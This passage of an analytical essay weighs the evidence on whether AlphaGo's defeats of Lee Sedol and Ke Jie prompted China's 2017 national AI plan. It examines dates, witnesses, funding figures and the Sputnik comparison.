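Chinese policy researchers were watching AI policy abroad. In a book that Ding translated in part, scholars at the internet company Tencent and a research institute under the industry ministry wrote that the United States had produced more AI strategies and policy reports than any other country, and described China as following the United States and Canada in issuing a national strategy. Chinese researchers had also been following American work. Min and colleagues compared the subjects of AI papers from the two countries and found that China lagged behind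 the United States until 2018, when the gap disappeared.

Ding considers American influence a reasonable hypothesis but warns that bias could lead analysts to overstate it. Analysts tend to assume that other governments react to events as their own would, so Americans may be too ready to see their own policies behind a Chinese plan. The White House reports also came too late to start the project, because the Academy's expert committee was already at work in September 2016, with most of its research topics chosen. The reports could more easily have influenced what the drafters added over the next ten months, such as the chapters on ethics, safety and retraining workers.

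Ding also reports that Baidu searches for "artificial intelligence" jumped when the first White House report came out, but that the biggest jump of 2016 followed AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol. Search figures mostly reflect what the public noticed, and officials drafting a national strategy may have learned more from the American reports than from a Go match.

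## What the evidence shows on the points in dispute

People who say that AlphaGo set off China's AI drive can mean at least four different things. Each should have left different evidence behind.

| Claim | What should have happened if it is right |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo began China's AI planning | Nobody was preparing a national AI programme before March 2016 |
| AlphaGo sped the planning up | Work already under way moved faster after the Seoul match |
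| AlphaGo raised AI's rank and funding | AI climbed the government's lists and received more money, and people involved connect this with the match |
| AlphaGo changed public and investor interest | Searches, start-ups or investment jumped soon after a match |

### Focusing events

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, public event that moves an issue up the political agenda, often helping proposals that already exist. John Kingdon described how this works in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of the American federal government. He found that problems, proposals and the political mood develop largely separately. Specialists may work on a proposal for years while politicians ignore it. When an event draws attention to a problem, they have a short time to present their proposal as the answer. Kingdon thought a crisis usually reinforced a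 concern people already had and seldom carried a subject to the top of the agenda alone.

Thomas Birkland narrowed the definition of a focusing event in *After Disaster* (1997), which deals with hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He limited it to sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or show that greater harm is possible, and that officials and the public learn of at about the same time. The Seoul match meets most of these conditions, but the one about harm is doubtful, because a Korean's defeat at Go hurt nobody in China and could only be a sign that the country might fall behind.

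The match came at a very good time for people who wanted state support for AI. AlphaGo won the first game on 9 March 2016, during the annual meetings of China's national legislature and its main political advisory body, when members send proposals to the central government. Beijing Review's *China Expects Greater AI Support* (2016), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, called the win "heartening news" for those lobbying for AI. Liu Qingfeng of iFlytek had proposed national AI laboratories and pilot zones. Robin Li of Baidu wanted rules for driverless cars and a national plan to develop them. The draft five-year plan before the legislature had covered AI devices and industrial robots since November 2015. The proposals and the draft plan did not depend on AlphaGo, but the match gave the lobbyists a larger audience, much as Kingdon would predict.

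### The dates

The most detailed timeline of the planning comes from a 2019 talk by Wu Fei, *交叉汇聚推动人工智能创新发展* (roughly, "Interdisciplinary work drives AI innovation"). Wu is a computer scientist at Zhejiang University and the lead author of the 2020 article that dated the plan "2015–2030". The table below lists his dates alongside the matches and the main government documents. The exact date of the 2016 science plan comes from *Innovation Ecosystems Theory Revisited* (Arenal, Armuña and colleagues, 2025).

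| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | Pan Yunhe discusses AI 2.0 with two other members of the Chinese Academy of Engineering |
| 21 December 2015 | The Academy approves a major study of AI 2.0 under Pan |
| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| 22 March 2016 | The study group holds its opening meeting and decides to propose a national AI programme |
| Mid-May 2016 | The group sends its proposal to the central government |
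| 17 July 2016 | The group meets to hear the central leaders' comments |
| 28 July 2016 | The five-year science plan lists fifteen megaprojects, none on AI |
| October 2016 | The White House publishes its first AI report |
| February 2017 | The government adds AI 2.0 as the sixteenth megaproject |
| 23–27 May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| 8 July 2017 | Date on the 2017 Plan |

AlphaGo did not start China's AI planning. The Academy approved its study eleven weeks before the first Seoul game, and DeepMind did not announce AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, the European champion, until 27 January 2016, after the study was approved. A report in Science and Technology Daily (2016), *围棋人机大战：且看两会上大咖怎么说* (roughly, "Man against machine at Go: what the big names say"), also supports Wu Fei's account. Pan told the newspaper on the day of the first game that the Academy was already launching an AI 2.0 plan.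 The 2015 study probably explains the starting date in Wu Fei's article, and it may be what the article's Chinese reader had in mind when he dated the drafting to January 2016.

The evidence that AlphaGo sped up the planning is much stronger. At a meeting one week after the last Seoul game, the group decided to take a proposal to the government instead of finishing its study first. The proposal went in almost two years before the Academy signed off the study in April 2018. This timing is consistent with AlphaGo having prompted the decision, but Wu Fei gives another reason. He says the group was following advice from "leaders" that AI work should "lay eggs along the way", meaning that it should produce useful results before the end. He doesn't name these leaders or connect their advice with the match. The organisers may also have fixed the date of the meeting before AlphaGo played.

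Wu Fei's talk also provides some evidence about Xi Jinping's reaction to AlphaGo, a story Allison and Schmidt told without a good source. Wu Fei headed his slide about the leaders' comments with a sentence saying that AI would profoundly change human life and change the world. Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, attributes nearly the same words to Xi in July 2016. So Xi probably did take a personal interest, but he did so four months after the match, in response to a proposal from the Academy. The match may have made him more receptive to the proposal, though neither Wu Fei nor Tan says so.

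The July 2016 list of megaprojects did not include AI, even though it came four months after the AlphaGo match. This omission counts against a sudden change of course, but not against a growing interest among the leaders. The Academy had sent its proposal only in mid-May, and its group heard the leaders' comments eleven days before the date on the science plan, when the list was probably almost final. *China's AI Agenda Advances*, a 2018 article by Elsa Kania in The Diplomat, also reports that central authorities had formally approved the drafting of a new AI plan by July.

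The leaders had also backed the Academy's proposal before the first White House report came out. The reports may still have helped AI become one of the megaprojects, but so may AlphaGo, and the dates don't show which did. It is also uncertain when AI was added. Ding puts it in February 2017, while Kania says the science ministry announced it in May. MIT Technology Review, reporting just after the Wuzhen match, placed it earlier in the year, which fits February better.

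Ke Jie's defeat came too late to have prompted the 2017 Plan. The plan is dated 42 days after his last game, and the drafting and three reviews would all have had to fit into that time. According to Wu Fei, the reviews were by a leading group on reform of the science system, a State Council meeting and the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top decision-making body. The match could still have affected late changes or the way officials promoted the plan. Ding's report dates the match to May 2016, a year too early, which obscures the timing problem.

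### The witnesses

The direct testimony that AlphaGo influenced Chinese politicians still comes from the two anonymous professors cited in the New York Times. They worked in a field that stood to receive the new funding, and readers can't check who they were or which officials they had spoken to.

Later writers have mostly repeated the professors' account rather than added to it. Ding cites the Times and writes that the match prompted "immediate reconsideration" of AI strategy among officials, a stronger claim than the professors made to Mozur. Kania is more cautious in The Diplomat, writing that AlphaGo appears to have catalysed the decision "in part" and that the first push may have come from companies. The main reason she gives for the match's influence, that it made Western AI look more advanced than China's, is plausible, but she names no official who gave that reason.

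Several Chinese scientists and executives spoke to Science and Technology Daily on the day of the first game. Yi Jianqiang, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, thought the match might act as a "detonator" for AI and attract more people to research. Xin Yingmei, who chaired a software company, expected Chinese developers to follow AlphaGo's lead and try to catch up in AI applications. Lin Huimin, who directed a state computer science laboratory, warned against exaggerating a win in a game with fixed rules. Pan laughed and said the win showed that AI had grown stronger, then turned to his own programme. These reactions and predictions are not evidence of what the government did afterwards.

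Tan Tieniu is a better witness because he was looking back. A computer vision researcher and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, he lectured the Standing Committee of the national legislature in 2018. He said that after Lee Sedol's defeat the public wrongly believed AI could do anything, and that as a result some local governments, companies and venture capital funds had "swarmed like bees" into the industry with unrealistic plans. Tan was complaining about the excitement, so he had little reason to invent it. His mention of local governments is important because, according to Kai-Fu Lee, they decide much of the actual spending.

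When Tan explained the central government's interest in AI to China's legislators, he cited Xi's statements, the premier's annual reports and the 2017 Plan, but not AlphaGo. An official speaking to that audience would likely do the same regardless of what had influenced Xi.

Pan and Wu Fei, who helped plan AI 2.0, both have reason to present the 2017 Plan as the product of Chinese research instead of a reaction to Google. CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* lists Pan as head of the 27-member body that advises on carrying out the plan, and Wu Fei works at Pan's university. Their interest in that account could explain why Wu Fei's timeline omits AlphaGo, but it gives little reason to doubt the dates, which many of his colleagues would have known.

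### Attention and money

The evidence for public interest is strong. Ding cites figures from the Wuzhen Institute, a Chinese research organisation, that show a jump in Baidu searches after Lee Sedol's defeat. The jump might have faded within weeks, but Tan was still complaining about the excitement two years later.

AlphaGo's effect on investors is harder to establish, because the boom had started before it played Lee Sedol. Baidu opened a deep-learning institute in 2013 and a laboratory in Silicon Valley in 2014. More than two years of the 2014–2016 surge in Ding's figures had passed before the Seoul match. There are no yearly totals, however, so most of the growth may have come at the end of that period.

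Funding for Chinese AI start-ups certainly leapt in 2017. The research firm CB Insights is the usual source for China's 48% share of the world's AI start-up funding that year. Tan quotes the same firm's worldwide total of $15.2 billion, up 141% on 2016. By these figures, Chinese start-ups raised about $7.3 billion, more than the roughly $6.3 billion that AI start-ups worldwide had raised the year before. Enthusiasm that began with AlphaGo's match in Seoul could have contributed to this. But companies founded in 2014 and 2015 were also reaching the size at which they needed large sums, and a few very large deals can change a country's share.

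Government spending is even harder to measure. MIT Technology Review reported in 2017 that Beijing had pledged to invest about $15 billion in AI by 2018. This looks like a misreading of the Internet Plus AI plan, which set a target of 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) for the size of the market. Arenal and colleagues describe a similar sum, €13 billion, as a market target. The budget figures in Ding's report cover categories broader than AI. An industrial fund gave 2.78 billion yuan to smart manufacturing in 2016, and the 2017 central budget set aside 5.28 billion yuan for Internet Plus and emerging industries. Neither figure shows how much went to AI, so they cannot confirm the professors' remark about new money.

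AI's rise as a policy priority is much clearer. Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy* points out that AI was only the eleventh item in the 2015 Internet Plus policy. Within two years it had become a megaproject, and by July 2017 it had its own State Council plan. This rise followed the Seoul match, but also the Academy's proposal, which the group might have sent even without the match.

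### What Sputnik changed in the United States

Americans had also prepared much of their response before Sputnik. The government had announced in July 1955 that it would launch a satellite. By 1956 the Army had a rocket that could probably have put one into orbit with an extra stage, and the Army launched Explorer 1 on 31 January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik. Physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had begun rewriting the high-school physics course in 1956. Members of Congress were already working on aid for students in the summer of 1957. Even NASA took over most of its first staff and laboratories from an aviation research agency founded in 1915.

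Sputnik's main effect was to get these ideas passed and funded by Congress. President Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA in July 1958. In September he signed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion over four years for student loans and for teaching in science, mathematics and languages. Earlier bills for federal aid to schools had repeatedly failed, partly over racial segregation and fear of federal control. The National Science Foundation's budget rose from $40 million to $134 million in one year.

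The Moon landing needed a further push after Sputnik. President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to it on 25 May 1961, six weeks after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space and about a month after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. So a government can react to a shock in about the time between Ke Jie's defeat and the 2017 Plan. But Kennedy announced one goal in a speech, while the Chinese drafters had to write a long document and take it through several reviews.

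The comparison with 1957 therefore works better if Sputnik is treated as a focusing event rather than the origin of everything that followed. In both countries, specialists had proposals ready when the shock came. However, the American case is much better documented. Politicians spoke openly about Sputnik in hearings and speeches, and Congress passed the main laws within eleven months of the launch. The 2017 Plan came almost sixteen months after the Seoul match and does not mention AlphaGo.

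Sputnik was also far more frightening. The Soviet Union was a hostile state, and the kind of rocket that launched the satellite could carry a nuclear warhead to an American city. AlphaGo was a company's game program and threatened nobody, although Chinese officers later saw military significance in it. DeepMind had described how it worked in *Nature* before the Seoul match, so Chinese engineers could read the paper and start copying the method. Americans had no comparable description of the Soviet rocket.

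South Korea, whose champion lost to AlphaGo, had a more obvious Sputnik moment than China. On 17 March 2016, two days after the last game, its government announced 1 trillion won (about $860 million) in AI funding over five years. According to a report in Nature that week, President Park Geun-hye said the country was lucky to have learned the importance of AI from the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late. No Chinese leader is known to have said anything similar in public.

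### Results against the 2017 Plan's targets

China seems to have reached its first set of goals on time. Gong (2024), in *China's Path to Artificial Intelligence Development*, reports that a 2020 review he took part in found progress on track despite the pandemic. By then, the government had set up fifteen open platforms through which leading companies share AI tools. Gong runs an institute devoted to China's AI strategy, so he is not neutral. He also reports that the number of AI companies his team tracks grew from just over 400 in 2017 to more than 4,000, though some of that growth may come from the team widening its coverage.

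The 2025 target for the core industry was 400 billion yuan. China's industry ministry estimated the actual figure at more than 1.2 trillion, which would also exceed the 2030 target. This result is less impressive because a broad definition of the core industry makes the target easier to meet.

The plan's technical goal for 2025 was to lead the world in some technologies and applications. There is a good case that China leads in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, but they are some months behind the strongest American models. The plan's deadline for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation is 2030.
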